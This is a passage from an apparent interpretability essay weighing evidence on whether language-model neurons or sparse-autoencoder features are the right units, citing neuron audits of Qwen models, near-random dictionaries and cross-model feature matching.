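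For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations as separate groups. About 90% of these groups had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the shares depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations the audit includes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes a very different earlier result, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 captured over half of the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

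A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks raised the language-modelling loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single role or a dominant one, although Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

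These results concern neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, so they do not rule out superposition in the residual stream, which is what most of the autoencoders used to measure width exponents reconstruct. Each block typically has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them write to it, so their contributions would overlap there even if every neuron responded to exactly one concept. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* likewise treats the number of concepts a neuron responds to and the number of features a layer represents as separate questions.

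The neurons also provide a ready-made dictionary, because each one writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction. Researchers could build an autoencoder whose decoder contains these directions, along with directions for token embeddings and attention outputs, and train only its encoder. If it reconstructed activations as well as an ordinary autoencoder with the same $N$ and $k$, that would strongly support the neuron-based view. Its loss curve would also depend on how often and how strongly neurons contribute, which researchers can measure without training an autoencoder. If it did much worse than the ordinary autoencoder, the learned latents would be capturing structure that single neurons do not.

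### Stable features as the units

Peng and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that the atomic features of their theory are real and autoencoders can recover them. If so, a misfit could mean that the autoencoder has too small a $k$ and merges features into what they call molecules. They suspect this happened in Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for neighbouring places in San Francisco point in similar directions.

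Their evidence is that this similarity is lower in larger autoencoders. Among latents for words beginning with "a" and a particular second letter, the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But $k$ also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the comparison doesn't show whether width or $k$ caused the drop.

The near-random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues are a problem for this view. The dictionary whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points had only 1.4 times the squared error of the unrestricted one. An autoencoder can therefore reach a low loss with directions that have little to do with atomic features. Agreement between separate training runs is better evidence than low loss. If two runs kept their latents that close to different random directions, latents that moved towards the same feature would typically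 have a similarity of only about 0.36. The autoencoders trained on text embeddings agreed far more often than that would allow, at least at small widths.

Peng and colleagues also speculate that different models share the same atomic features and that larger models learn more of them. They compared the 131,072-latent autoencoders for their two embedding models by how similarly latents fired on the same texts. About 11,000 latents (8% of each dictionary) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. The shared latents included ones for trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. These matches show that the two models share some features, but not that they share most of them.

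Two models that represent the same features should also have the same $s$, since a feature's frequency depends on the texts. Their width exponents should then agree if $k$ is large enough and both models give features similar relative magnitudes. The autoencoders for the two embedding models already provide most of what this comparison needs. Equal exponents would not prove that the features are shared, because the texts could also make the exponents equal. A clear difference would mean that the models differ in their features or relative magnitudes, or that something other than features sets the exponent.
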